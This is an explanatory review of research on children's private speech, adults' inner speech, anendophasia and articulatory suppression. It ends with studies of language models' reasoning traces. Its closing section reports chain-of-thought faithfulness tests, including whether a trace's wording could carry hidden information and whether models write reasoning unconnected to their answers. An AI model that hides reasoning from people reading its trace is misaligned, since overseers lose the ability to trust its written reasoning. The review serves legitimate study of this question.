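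Blocking both private and inner speech gives a better test. Lidstone and colleagues compared how well 7- to 10-year-olds planned Tower of London moves while repeating a word and while tapping a foot. On problems of intermediate difficulty, the children who talked to themselves most while tapping also showed the largest drop in performance when they had to repeat the word. This links children's audible self-talk to something they relied on, at least in that task.

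### How much of internalization researchers have observed

The evidence for internalization is indirect, because nobody can observe a spoken sentence turning into a silent one. Vygotsky noticed that schoolchildren who met an obstacle often looked at it in silence and then solved the problem. When he asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what preschoolers say aloud. He also found that between the ages of three and seven, private speech becomes harder for others to understand as it becomes rarer. If children were only getting better at adapting to listeners, as Piaget held, the remaining private speech should have become easier to understand.

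Vygotsky explained this change by what speakers can leave out. When people waiting for the "B" tram see it approach, they say "It's coming", or just "B", because everyone knows the subject. Someone talking to themselves always knows the subject, so they can drop it and keep only what is new. Private speech therefore becomes condensed, like inner speech, before it becomes silent.

Memory experiments also suggest that children begin to name things silently at about seven. From that age, they remember a set of pictures less well if the pictures' names sound alike. This effect tends to be stronger in children who guide themselves aloud on the Tower of London task, so private speech and silent naming may be connected. But Jarrold and Citroen tested five- to nine-year-olds and found that the effect grew with age even when the task didn't require turning pictures into words. Their simulation showed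 that younger children may seem to lack the effect because they remember so little overall. The apparent switch to inner speech at seven may therefore be a gradual improvement in memory.

Toddlers may be able to hold speech sounds in mind as early as 18 months, before they talk to themselves. If so, private speech can't be what first makes silent words possible. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough reply that Vygotsky's theory is about how children come to use language to guide themselves, not about the mental abilities that let them do it.

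If private speech grows out of conversation, children who have less early conversation should develop it later. In *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children*, Vissers, Tomas and Law (2020) cite evidence that deaf and hard-of-hearing children raised by deaf mothers signed to themselves more often and more maturely than those raised by hearing mothers. Deaf parents are more likely to share a full language with a deaf child from birth. This fits Vygotsky's account, though the families probably differ in other ways too.

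The main difficulty in studying this change is that a quiet child may be using inner speech constantly or not at all, and young children are poor at reporting their own thoughts. The shift from talking to muttering to silence is well documented across age groups. It is reasonable to infer that children who have gone silent still use the same words for the same purpose, but researchers have only partly confirmed this. The inference fits a comparison of children aged 5 to 17, in which older children still talked aloud but only the five-year-olds did better when they talked aloud more.

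### A language model told to play with blocks

Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, asked whether a language model produces anything similar. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because it isn't a reasoning model. They told it that it was a three- or four-year-old child in a room with blocks on the floor and added, "You are the only person in the room". The model then wrote 20 short passages in a row, with its earlier output included in the input each time. After the researchers removed descriptions of actions, eight of these runs yielded 509 utterances, such as "Ooo, blocky!"

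Two researchers sorted the utterances into ten categories that Winsler and colleagues had devised in 2003 for children, including plans, commands to oneself, questions and descriptions of the task or surroundings. The two researchers' classifications agreed closely. Liang and colleagues then compared the share of utterances in each category with the shares in two studies of three- and four-year-olds, using a correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when two sets of shares rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

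| Comparison | r |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the 32 children of Winsler and colleagues (2003) | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o and 18 Turkish children studied by Uçar and Sofu (2021) | 0.93 |
| The two groups of children | 0.13 |

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Winsler's children had to copy a particular model with support from an adult, whereas the Turkish children played freely, and GPT-4o was in effect told to do the same. This is plausible, but the correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems. It is based on only ten pairs of numbers, and descriptions of the task or surroundings made up an unusually large share of both sets (48.8% of GPT-4o's utterances). One large shared category can produce a high correlation even if the smaller ones match poorly.

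The training text could explain the match even if GPT-4o wasn't guiding itself. Writers have to describe a scene for readers who can't see it, and Liang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to do the same. They also suggest that it often praised and encouraged itself because its later training favored supportive language. It never produced an utterance outside the nine named categories, while 20.6% of the remarks of Winsler's children fell outside them. Developers train models to stick to the prompt, whereas children wander off the subject. Liang and colleagues accept that critics could see the utterances as echoes of children's stories.

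The talk in the experiment also had no real task to guide, because there were no blocks and the model invented both the actions and the talk. Its earlier words influenced its later ones, but that is true of any text a language model writes. A comparison with Vygotsky's or Fernyhough and Fradley's work would need a task the model could fail, so that researchers could vary the difficulty and test whether removing the talk made the model do worse.

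Liang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, an older model, to recall lists of 100, 200 or 300 items. The prompt didn't mention strategies or feelings, but the model inserted remarks such as "as best you can", which it didn't do with lists of seven. The researchers liken this to children talking more when a task is demanding. But they didn't test whether the remarks improved recall, and a model may produce common phrases when it can no longer reproduce a long list.

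### The order of development

Children learn language while using it with people who respond. A child asks for the red block and gets it, or hears "try the big one first" and later says the same thing alone. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, mostly for others to read. That text includes worked solutions and advice, so the model learns the language of guidance without having taken part in the exchanges. Developers later reward a reasoning model for text that leads to right answers. Children and models both learn language meant for others before they use it alone, but children begin using it alone during their own activities, while developers train models to do so with rewards.

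Children may also learn language partly from their own talk. *The missing half of language learning* argues that models built to imitate children's learning leave this out, because they learn only from language they did not produce. In reinforcement learning, models do learn from text they have written themselves, but at a much later stage than children do.

Liang and colleagues note that people talk aloud most when they first struggle with a task and less as they master it. Children's self-talk also gets shorter and quieter over the years, whereas R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew longer as its accuracy rose during DeepSeek's training. Children can leave unsaid whatever they already have in mind, but a standard model has to write some results down before it can build on them.

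OpenAI's finding that better-trained models can solve more problems without a written trace shows only that the models no longer need the text to reach those answers. The change looks a little like private speech becoming inner speech, but Vygotsky also had children's reports as evidence. Schoolchildren who had worked silently could tell him what they had been thinking, and it sounded like the talk they had given up.

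## How much inner speech people report, and people who report none

Adults can say whether they talk to themselves, but few could say how often. They also tend to assume their own experience is typical. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) found that people who reported more inner speech also thought it was more common in others. The amount of inner speech researchers find depends heavily on how they ask about it.

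### Questionnaires and beepers

Most researchers measure inner speech with questionnaires. In the Internal Representations Questionnaire, people rate statements about the form their thoughts usually take, such as a conversation with themselves or a mental picture. Roebuck and Lupyan presented it in *Individual differences in the propensity to verbalize* as a way to learn whether a tendency to think in words predicts how well people think or is "merely epiphenomenal", meaning that the words only accompany the thinking.

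In the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire, people rate how far their inner speech resembles a dialogue, how condensed it is, whether it includes other people's voices, and whether they use it to judge or motivate themselves. When Simon McCarthy-Jones and Charles Fernyhough introduced the questionnaire in 2011, 75–80% of participants reported dialogue and self-evaluation. Fewer reported condensed speech or other people's voices.

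A "verbal" score on the Internal Representations Questionnaire may combine somewhat different habits in different countries. Uchiyama (2026), in *Cultural variation in the structure of internal representations*, gave the questionnaire to people in China and Japan and found that Japanese answers clustered differently from those of the original American sample.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed descriptive experience sampling so that people wouldn't have to generalize about themselves. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random during an ordinary day, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. Interviewers question them about the notes, usually within 24 hours, without offering a list of experiences to choose from. The interviewers then write a description, which other interviewers comment on and correct. After several days of sampling, the researchers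 classify the experiences and calculate the share that included inner speech.

Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used this method in 2008 and found inner speech in roughly a quarter of the moments they sampled. In about 22% of moments, people reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought without words or images. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, but she wasn't aware of saying the question or picturing either vehicle.

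### Why the answers disagree

Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, used both questionnaires and sampling to estimate inner speech in the same people. The questionnaires gave much higher estimates, and they called the two sets of estimates "irreconcilably discrepant". They concluded that questionnaires exaggerate how often people talk to themselves. This could happen if people remember the times they talked to themselves and forget the hours when they didn't.

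Critics of the comparison reply that the numbers measure different things. On one of the questionnaires, the Self-Talk Scale, people rate how often they talk to themselves in particular situations. Someone who always talks to themselves when lost may seldom get lost, so they can give a high rating and still say few silent words in a typical hour. On the other questionnaire, people mark from 0 to 100 how much of their experience takes the form of inner speech, images, feelings and two other kinds of experience, rating each separately. In an earlier study, the average for each of the five was between 35% and 69%, so the averages added up to far more than 100%. The kinds can overlap, since a person can feel anxious while talking silently, but people probably don't treat the scale as a true percentage.

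Reports from sampling can also be inaccurate. Participants have to remember a moment from as much as a day earlier, and the interviewers' questions may shape what they recall. Participants may also leave out a few silent words that seemed unimportant. The comparison also used small samples. With 12 people, a measured correlation of zero between the two methods is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57, so the data can't establish whether people who score highest on a questionnaire also have the most inner speech from moment to moment.

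Differences in wording are probably only part of the explanation. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, had people rate four kinds of inner speech in general, then used a phone app to ask about the same kinds at random moments. People reported less of every kind at random moments. General and momentary ratings were correlated for only two of the four kinds, and not at all for evaluative and motivational speech. Questionnaires may therefore be a poor guide both to how much inner speech people have and to who has more of it, which is a problem for any study that uses them to sort people into groups.

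### Comparing people who report more and less

Nedergaard and Lupyan did sort people this way. They invited people with high or low scores on the verbal items of the Internal Representations Questionnaire, which 1,037 students and online workers had already filled in. They excluded ten people for reasons such as answering at random, which left 47 with high scores and 46 with low scores. The groups were similar in age, gender and education. Four people in the low group and none in the high group were not native speakers of English. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could slightly affect results on tests that use English words.

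Everyone did four tasks:

- **Recall.** Participants saw five written words, one at a time, and typed them in order. The words either sounded alike ("bought", "taut", "wart"), looked alike ("rough", "dough", "bough") or did neither.
- **Rhymes.** Participants saw two pictures and judged whether their names rhymed. Some rhyming names had similar spellings, such as "sock" and "clock", and others did not, such as "drawer" and "door".
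- **Switching.** Participants alternately added 3 to a number and subtracted 3 from the next. A color or symbol showed which to do, or they had to remember what they had done last.
- **Telling pictures apart.** Participants judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were exactly the same picture.

| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
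| Words that look alike, out of 5 | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words that sound alike, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, correct | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling, correct | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Pairs that don't rhyme, correct | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Switching without a cue, correct | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Switching without a cue, time per problem | 2.68 s | 2.71 s |
| Telling pictures apart, correct | 95.6% | 95.5% |

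People with higher verbal scores recalled more words and judged rhymes more accurately, and both results were statistically significant. The link with memory was modest, with recall about 0.17 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31) for each additional standard deviation in verbal score. The group with low verbal scores averaged about a tenth of a second slower on rhymes, but Nedergaard and Lupyan found no significant relationship between verbal score and speed.

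Other experiments suggest that people silently remind themselves what to do next, so the researchers had expected that people with less inner speech might do worse at switching tasks without a cue. But verbal score predicted neither speed nor accuracy. The group with low verbal scores may have used another kind of reminder that worked just as well.

The silhouette task tested whether names affect what people see. People take longer to notice that two pictures differ if both show cats than if one shows a cat and the other a dog. If silently naming the animals causes this delay, it should be smaller in people with little inner speech. But the delay did not vary with verbal score. The delay may not depend on language, or the task may be too fast for inner speech to matter.

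Talking aloud seemed to make up for having less inner speech. Thirteen people in the low group and ten in the high group said they had talked aloud to remember the words. Those in the low group who did so recalled about as many words as the high group. The same pattern appeared with rhymes, where about half of each group had named the pictures aloud. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that using speech helps, whether it is silent or audible. If so, the words people say to themselves support their thinking, at least when they are remembering words or comparing sounds. But participants chose whether to talk, as children do in studies of private speech, so those who talked may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

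The study was too small to be conclusive on its own. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between the groups, and a smaller chance of detecting smaller differences, so the null results on switching and silhouettes do not rule out small effects. Nedergaard and Lupyan warn that the results on talking aloud are even less certain, because they depend on comparing differences between subgroups. They also did not preregister the study (publish their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data). With four tasks and several measures for each, some differences could have appeared by chance.

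A trait such as conscientiousness could also influence both the questionnaire answers and the test scores. Nedergaard and Lupyan reply that such a general difference should have affected all four tasks. This is reasonable, but most people got nearly everything right on the switching and silhouette tasks, which left little room for accuracy to differ.

### Whether anyone has no inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan consulted people who say they have no inner speech and proposed the name "anendophasia" for the trait. They modeled it partly on "aphantasia", the name for a lack of mental imagery. That name had helped people without imagery find one another and had given researchers a term to search for. They argue that anendophasia isn't just a lack of imagined sound, since many people who report it can still imagine music.

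But their study did not test people with no inner speech. Most people score high on the verbal items, so the low group was low only by comparison, and many of its members reported some inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge this and suggest screening a larger population for people who report none. Until someone does, we can't tell whether having no inner speech has the same effects as having little.

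Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that the group differences are a real contribution, but argues that neither they nor the earlier studies and personal accounts are compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. This objection seems right about the experiment, because a difference between people with more and less inner speech can't show that anyone has none.

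Hurlburt thinks both sides have partly misunderstood the problem. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), he distinguishes a construct, such as verbal ability, from an experience. Researchers validate a measure of a construct by checking that it predicts what it should, as Nedergaard and Lupyan did when they linked verbal scores to memory and rhyming. But to find out whether someone experiences words, they need a faithful description of particular moments. A questionnaire score could predict memory well even if the people with the lowest scores were wrong about their own inner experience. In Hurlburt's view, Nedergaard and Lupyan studied a construct and then drew conclusions about an experience.

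He nevertheless suggests that people with no inner speech, or almost none, do exist and are probably common. He adds that it may be impossible in practice to tell the two apart. A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that someone has inner speech at one moment in 50, and that researchers sample 24 moments. The chance that they find no inner speech at all is:

0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

So more often than not, this person would look exactly like someone who never has inner speech. More beeps would make that less likely, but no number of them could prove that a person has no inner speech.

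As of December 2026, Nedergaard and Lupyan do not appear to have published a reply, and no one seems to have directly replicated their study.

### Speech that people may not notice

If people who report little inner speech plan and reason as well as everyone else, then planning and reasoning don't require the experience of words. The switching results suggest that words aren't required, since the low group did the arithmetic and kept track of the next step about as well as the high group. But the arithmetic was only adding and subtracting 3, and Nedergaard and Lupyan didn't test anything as demanding as planning a trip or working through a proof.

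Even a convincing result on harder tasks would apply only to inner speech that people notice. The recall scores give some reason to think that the low group used the sounds of words. The high group recalled 0.76 fewer words when the words sounded alike than when they were unrelated, and the low group recalled 0.67 fewer. The two drops did not differ significantly. Psychologists usually take such a drop as a sign that people hold words in memory as sounds, so members of the low group may have rehearsed the words silently without thinking of this as inner speech. Or they may have noticed the rehearsal. That would be consistent with their questionnaire answers, which were about their usual habits, because a memory test gives almost anyone a reason to rehearse.

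Vicente and Martínez Manrique have suggested that unsymbolized thinking may come from the same process as inner speech. If so, the woman wondering about the pickup truck might have started to put her question into words without getting far enough to hear it. She might equally have had a thought that involved no language, since her description fits both.

Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues, in *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, tried to distinguish between such possibilities with a rhyme task. Of their 53 participants, 10 reported no auditory imagery, 14 weak imagery and 29 typical imagery. Participants judged rhymes either during articulatory suppression or while tapping a foot. Suppression slowed all three groups, but it reduced accuracy less in people with weak or no imagery. Pesci and colleagues think these people still work out how a word sounds but stop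 before planning the mouth movements, so they have no inner voice to interrupt. They call this condensed inner speech, although it lacks the experience of sound rather than words from a sentence.

This preliminary study had only ten people in the key group, and the researchers are running a larger one. If people without auditory imagery were worse at rhymes to begin with, as Nedergaard and Lupyan's low group was, their accuracy may also have had less room to fall. But if the result holds up, some people who never hear an inner voice still use the sounds of words to judge rhymes.

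## What people do worse when inner speech is blocked

Questionnaires and beepers miss any inner speech that people don't notice. Articulatory suppression can reveal it. The experimenter occupies people's speech by having them repeat a word such as "Monday" during a task, and measures how their performance changes. If inner speech only accompanies the task, they should do about as well as they do without repeating the word.

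### Why experimenters also use tapping

Doing two things at once is hard even when neither involves words. Suppose people solve 70% of a set of puzzles in silence, 62% while tapping a foot, and 50% while repeating a word to block inner speech. The eight-point drop with tapping comes from having a second task. Only the further 12-point drop is evidence that people were using words to solve the puzzles. Without the tapping condition, an experimenter would attribute all 20 points to the loss of inner speech.

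Tapping works as a control only if it is as demanding as repeating a word. Both require movement and some attention to keep time. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, compared the two on the Identical Pictures Test, a visual task that they assumed people do without words. The two affected performance equally. This supports using tapping as a control, though the two may not be equally demanding on other tests.

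Sometimes the main task includes its own control. Williams, Bowler and Jarrold (2012), in *Inner speech is used to mediate short-term memory, but not planning*, showed 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic adults series of pictures, at one picture per second, and asked them to recall each series in order. The pictures' names sounded alike in some series ("cat", "hat", "map") but not in others ("drum", "shoe", "fork"). Participants watched either in silence or while repeating "Tuesday" or "Thursday" to a metronome. The scores below count the series they recalled, with partial credit for partly correct ones.

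| Names of the pictures | Group | In silence | Repeating a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound different | Autistic | 13.69 | 9.17 |
| Sound different | Non-autistic | 13.79 | 10.04 |
| Sound alike | Autistic | 9.35 | 8.46 |
| Sound alike | Non-autistic | 10.06 | 9.68 |

Repeating a word removed most of the advantage of names that sound different. This suggests that people had been silently naming the pictures and could no longer do so, since distraction alone should have hurt recall of both kinds of series. They still remembered a good deal, perhaps from how the pictures looked.

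### Switching between addition and subtraction

Emerson and Miyake had people work through lists of arithmetic problems, adding in one problem and subtracting in the next. Meanwhile, people said "a-b-c" every 750 milliseconds or tapped a foot. The measure was the switch cost, which in this kind of test is:

switch cost = time for an alternating list − average time for lists with only one operation

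If an alternating list takes 50 seconds and the single-operation lists average 40, the switch cost is 10 seconds. The subtraction removes the time spent on the arithmetic itself and any slowing that affects all the lists equally. Emerson and Miyake found that suppression "dramatically" increased the switch cost, and did so more than tapping did.

In three further experiments, Emerson and Miyake varied the cues that told people what to do next, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of tasks. Only the cues changed the size of the suppression effect. They concluded that people cue themselves by silently naming the next operation, and that the sound of a word such as "subtract" brings the task to mind. A cue on the page makes this unnecessary. In other experiments, which fit this explanation, suppression increased the switch cost compared with both silence and tapping when there were no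 cues, but had no effect when there were cues.

Saying "a-b-c" impaired performance no more on harder tasks than on easier ones. This also suggests that the impairment didn't come from using up general attention, since that would be expected to affect harder tasks more.

In *Inner speech as a retrieval aid for task goals* (2004), Miyake, Emerson and colleagues presented cues in random order so that people couldn't prepare by remembering a sequence. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, suppression substantially hurt performance when the task changed but had little effect when it stayed the same.

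Suppression shows what happens when people can't talk to themselves, but not how much they do so otherwise. *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* recorded muscle activity in the larynx while people switched between mathematical tasks and were free to use words. It found more inner speech when people had to keep track of the tasks themselves. A second experiment separated the extra time people need to change task rather than repeat it from the general slowing that comes from having two tasks in play, even when the task repeats. Emerson and Miyake's measure combines the two. Inner speech was more involved in the general slowing. People may therefore use words more to keep track of what they are supposed to be doing than to make each change.

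Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people who reported little inner speech switched tasks as well as others did. That finding seems to conflict with these results, but those people have had years to develop other reminders, whereas suppression suddenly takes away a person's usual method.

### Planning on tower puzzles

Planning is a harder test because it involves choosing steps as well as remembering them. Most studies use the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move balls or disks between pegs to match a model in as few moves as possible. Vygotsky's theory predicts that people plan in words, but the results conflict.

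Lidstone and colleagues first gave 30 children, with an average age of nine, the standard puzzle. They did as well while repeating "Monday" as while tapping. On the videos, they took only about three seconds to make their first move, and no longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, so they had probably planned very little. The researchers then tested 30 other children with a version that forced them to plan by making them work out the moves in their heads and say how many they needed before moving the disks. These children solved significantly fewer puzzles while repeating "Monday" than while tapping.

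That result has some weaknesses. Lidstone and colleagues expected suppression to do little harm on the hardest puzzles, which they thought the children would fail with or without words, but it did about equal harm at every level of difficulty. The new version also required the children to remember a whole sequence of moves, so the words may have helped them remember a plan rather than make one. Lidstone and colleagues reply, correctly, that planning without memory would be of little use, but the distinction still matters for deciding what the words do.

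Repeating "Monday" and tapping may not have been equally hard second tasks either. In the forced-planning version, children lapsed in repeating "Monday" on 19.6% of puzzles and in tapping on 8.8%. Children also lapsed more often with "Monday" in the first experiment, where repeating it didn't affect their performance on the puzzles. This counts somewhat against the idea that the word was just more distracting, though children had more attention to spare in the first experiment.

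In 1999, Louise Phillips and colleagues found the opposite in adults aged 18 to 25, using a version with five disks. Suppression didn't cause extra moves, and it made people faster. The researchers compared suppression only with silence, which would normally exaggerate its harm, so finding no harm is more convincing. Lidstone and colleagues suggested that adults might depend less on words, or that the five-disk puzzle might make different demands.

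Wallace, Peng and Williams (2017), in *Interfering with Inner Speech Selectively Disrupts Problem-Solving*, cast doubt on both explanations. They tested 51 adults, mostly students, on a computer version that also had five disks. Each person did one set of 12 puzzles while saying "Monday" once a second and another while tapping at the same rate. People made an average of 4.67 unnecessary moves per set with "Monday" and 3.20 with tapping, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Each set required at least 60 moves, so people averaged about 65 moves with "Monday" and 63 with tapping. Wallace and colleagues hadn't told people to plan ahead, so suppression can worsen performance even without that instruction.

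The effects also varied widely around the average. Suppression hurt performance more than tapping did in 32 people, tapping hurt it more in 16, and the two hurt it equally in three. The 32 also rated themselves as better at monitoring their own behavior in daily life, as Wallace and colleagues had predicted. But the groups differed on only one of the questionnaire's nine scales, so this could be chance. Chance could also have affected the grouping, because a person who happened to do badly while tapping would be more likely to land in the group that tapping seemed to hurt more, whether or not they used fewer words.

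Researchers have also used tower puzzles to test whether autistic people plan with less inner speech. If inner speech comes from conversation, as Vygotsky thought, people who had less early conversation might rely on it less. Fifteen autistic and 16 non-autistic adults from Williams and colleagues' memory experiment also did the Tower of London. Suppression substantially impaired planning in the non-autistic group but not in the autistic group, although both groups had used words to remember pictures. So people may use inner speech for one purpose and not for another. But the groups were small, and the researchers compared suppression with silence, so some of the impairment in the non-autistic group may have come from doing two things at once.

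Williams and colleagues found reasons to doubt earlier work on this question. In a 2009 study of adolescents, suppression significantly impaired planning only in the non-autistic group (by 0.47 standard deviations, against 0.21 in the autistic group). But the difference between the two effects was not significant, so the study couldn't show that the groups planned differently. In another study, each child did one tower puzzle per condition, apparently the same one all three times, so practice could have affected the results.

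### Across 101 studies

In 2022, Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies of verbal interference. Besides articulatory suppression, the studies had people hold words in memory, make judgments about words, or repeat speech as they heard it (shadowing). The main tasks ranged from sorting objects to finding one's way around a room.

The reviewers found good evidence that words help in three kinds of situation:

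- **Items with ready names.** People remember or sort things less well when they can't name them, provided the things have familiar names.
- **Self-cueing.** People use words to remind themselves which rule applies now or what to do next.
- **Mental arithmetic.** People use words to hold numbers while they calculate, like the carried 1 in 47 + 38.

The evidence was weaker for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), reasoning about shapes and patterns that are hard to name, and combining different kinds of spatial information. A well-known 1999 study found that disoriented people had more trouble combining the shape of a room with a landmark during verbal interference than during tapping, but the reviewers didn't find convincing support for such an effect across the wider literature.

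This pattern makes sense if words mainly help people keep named things in mind, because a person has no word to rehearse for a shape without a name. The reviewers caution that a lack of interference doesn't prove that language plays no part, since these experiments test its role in only one way.

Words may also matter more when a task is new. In two experiments with 68 people in total, participants learned by trial and error which response went with each of five objects. While they were still learning the rules, repeating a word impaired their performance more than tapping did. Theories of skill learning predict this, because in them people first describe a task to themselves and later rely on a practiced routine that needs no words. Suppression may therefore have no effect on a familiar task even if words helped the person learn it.

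### What repeating a syllable disrupts

Saying "ba, ba, ba" interferes with reasoning, which is odd because repeating a syllable requires almost no choice of words and no grammar. If people reasoned in silent sentences, one might expect them to keep composing those sentences while their mouths were busy.

Gerwien, von Stutterheim and Rummel (2022), in *What is the interference in “verbal interference”?*, tested whether holding syllables in memory interferes with forming a message, which is the first stage of speaking in Levelt's model. The speaker then finds the words and prepares their sounds. In the first experiment, people named pictures of simple objects as quickly and accurately as possible, either while holding syllables in memory for later recall or in one of two conditions without that load. In the second, they responded to pictures of actions. Neither experiment showed interference.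 The researchers concluded that occupying the stage that holds speech sounds doesn't significantly affect forming a message. People also produced the names, so they could apparently still find the words. The result doesn't settle what continuous repetition does, because holding syllables in memory for a moment is a different task.

If suppression blocks only the later stages of inner speech, people whose performance doesn't suffer may still be thinking in words that never reach the stage of sound, and those who do worse may have lost only the ability to rehearse or hear the words. How much inner speech continues during suppression depends on what inner speech is. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, contrast the view that inner speech simulates the movements of speaking with the view that it stops before articulation.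 Suppression should block most inner speech on the first view, but on the second, condensed inner speech in particular could continue.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought* that repeating syllables engages brain areas for producing and perceiving speech, not the areas that process words and grammar. Most philosophers who think language is necessary for thought mean words and grammar. Kean and colleagues therefore think that even a well-designed suppression study would be hard to use as evidence for such theories.

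They also think that many studies aren't well designed. In their view, the verbal and nonverbal second tasks should be equally hard when done alone, the verbal task should harm performance on the main task reliably more than the nonverbal one does, and the nonverbal task should harm performance on some other task. Without that last check, a second task such as tapping may be too easy to count as a control. Emerson and Miyake's picture test partly meets these requirements. Wallace and colleagues' study meets them less well. It found a larger effect of the verbal task, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that saying a two-syllable word may be harder than tapping once, and they didn't include another main task that tapping might have disrupted.

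Differences between the second tasks may explain some of the conflicting results. De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 suppression studies from the past decade and found no agreed standard. People repeated anything from "la" to "December" or "753". Some spoke aloud, while others whispered or only mouthed the words, which an experimenter can't check. Some kept to a set rhythm and others chose their own. A word such as "Monday" could bring its meaning to mind, while "la" would not, and a long number uses more working memory than a short one. Few experiments have tested whether these choices matter.

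Experimenters could use a second task that relies more on words and grammar, such as shadowing a story (repeating it aloud while hearing it). If shadowing hurt planning more than an equally hard nonverbal task did, that would be better evidence that planning uses sentences. But following a story takes much more attention than repeating a syllable, so a fair comparison would be harder to find.

### Support rather than carrying

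Suppressing inner speech mostly seems to remove an aid to the task. In Williams and colleagues' study, it reduced recall of pictures with different-sounding names by about 27% in the non-autistic group and 33% in the autistic group, but both groups could still remember pictures. Adults made only one or two more moves across a dozen tower puzzles. When people switch tasks, a written cue can replace the silent word, so the switching itself doesn't depend on inner speech. Kean and colleagues allow for this kind of help, suggesting that people use words, as they use digits or diagrams, to hold partial results while the reasoning happens elsewhere.

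The results don't rule out that words carry the reasoning itself. People under suppression may switch to a slower method that needs no words, which would hide how much they normally rely on words. In mental arithmetic, remembering a number may also be part of the calculation, as Munroe argues about the silently repeated "six". To show that words carry the reasoning, researchers would need a task that people can do only with inner speech, even when they have another way to store the intermediate results, and none of these experiments provides one.

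## What language models do worse without written reasoning

Researchers can edit a language model's reasoning trace and run the model again from that point, which they can't do with a person's inner speech. They can also stop the model from writing a trace at all.

### Five ways to interfere with a trace

Suppose that a model has written "7 + 8 = 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; the answer is 85." Researchers can do five things to find out whether it needed those steps:

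- **Forbid the trace.** The model has to answer 47 + 38 immediately.
- **Cut it short.** The model sees only "7 + 8 = 15" and has to answer from there.
- **Insert an error.** The model sees "7 + 8 = 16" and carries on. An answer of 86 would mean that it used the false step.
- **Paraphrase it.** Another model rewords the steps. If accuracy falls, something in the exact wording mattered.
- **Replace it with filler.** The model gets a row of dots where the steps were.

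In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used the last four on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's answers with and without the trace differed less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The same model, writing in the same style, seems to have used its steps for algebra, while for science it seems to have mostly written them alongside an answer it already had.

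Dots didn't improve accuracy. Paraphrasing didn't reduce it much, so the model's choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information. On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also found little relation between how much a trace changed the answers and how much it improved accuracy, so a model can follow its steps closely without becoming more accurate.

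Tests that insert errors into a model's written reasoning are harder to interpret now than in 2023. If researchers insert "7 + 8 = 16" and the model still gives the correct answer, 85, it may have ignored the written reasoning, or it may have caught the mistake, as reasoning models often do. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have to check whether the model wrote a correction.

### Which sentences matter

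Cutting a trace short shows roughly when the answer settles, but not which sentence settled it. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues tested sentences one at a time. They stopped an open reasoning model just before a given sentence and had it continue from there 100 times. They then selected the continuations that began with a sentence different in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence. They took a larger difference between the two sets of answers to mean that the sentence mattered more.

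One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the number is 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. The model was on course to answer 20, which is what you get by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. That count is one too high because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits. The model then wrote that it could convert the number to decimal and check. That sentence contains no arithmetic, but it changed the model's final answer.

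Across the problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation. The calculations may still be necessary. If someone deletes "4 + 3 + 1 = 8", the model will probably write it again in the next sentence, and the final answer won't change. Resampling finds the places where the reasoning could have gone another way, so a step that every route to the answer includes will get a low score, even if it is necessary.

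### Dots in place of steps

In a standard transformer, replacing written reasoning steps with filler such as dots doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the words from the effect of the computation, even if the number of forward passes stays the same. Each dot adds a position at which the network can compute, and later positions can use the results. But a dot supplied by the researcher doesn't give the next pass a written result to build on, as a "15" written by the model would. Filler therefore lets a model do more work in parallel, but not a longer series of steps.

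Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that this extra room for computation can be enough, even when a model fills it with dots instead of written reasoning. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. This problem suits filler dots because the network can check many triples at once. With the dots, the model solved lists that it couldn't solve when it answered directly. But it learned to use them only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts, and not when each step in those solutions depended on the last. Pfau and colleagues thought ordinary training text was unlikely to teach this skill.

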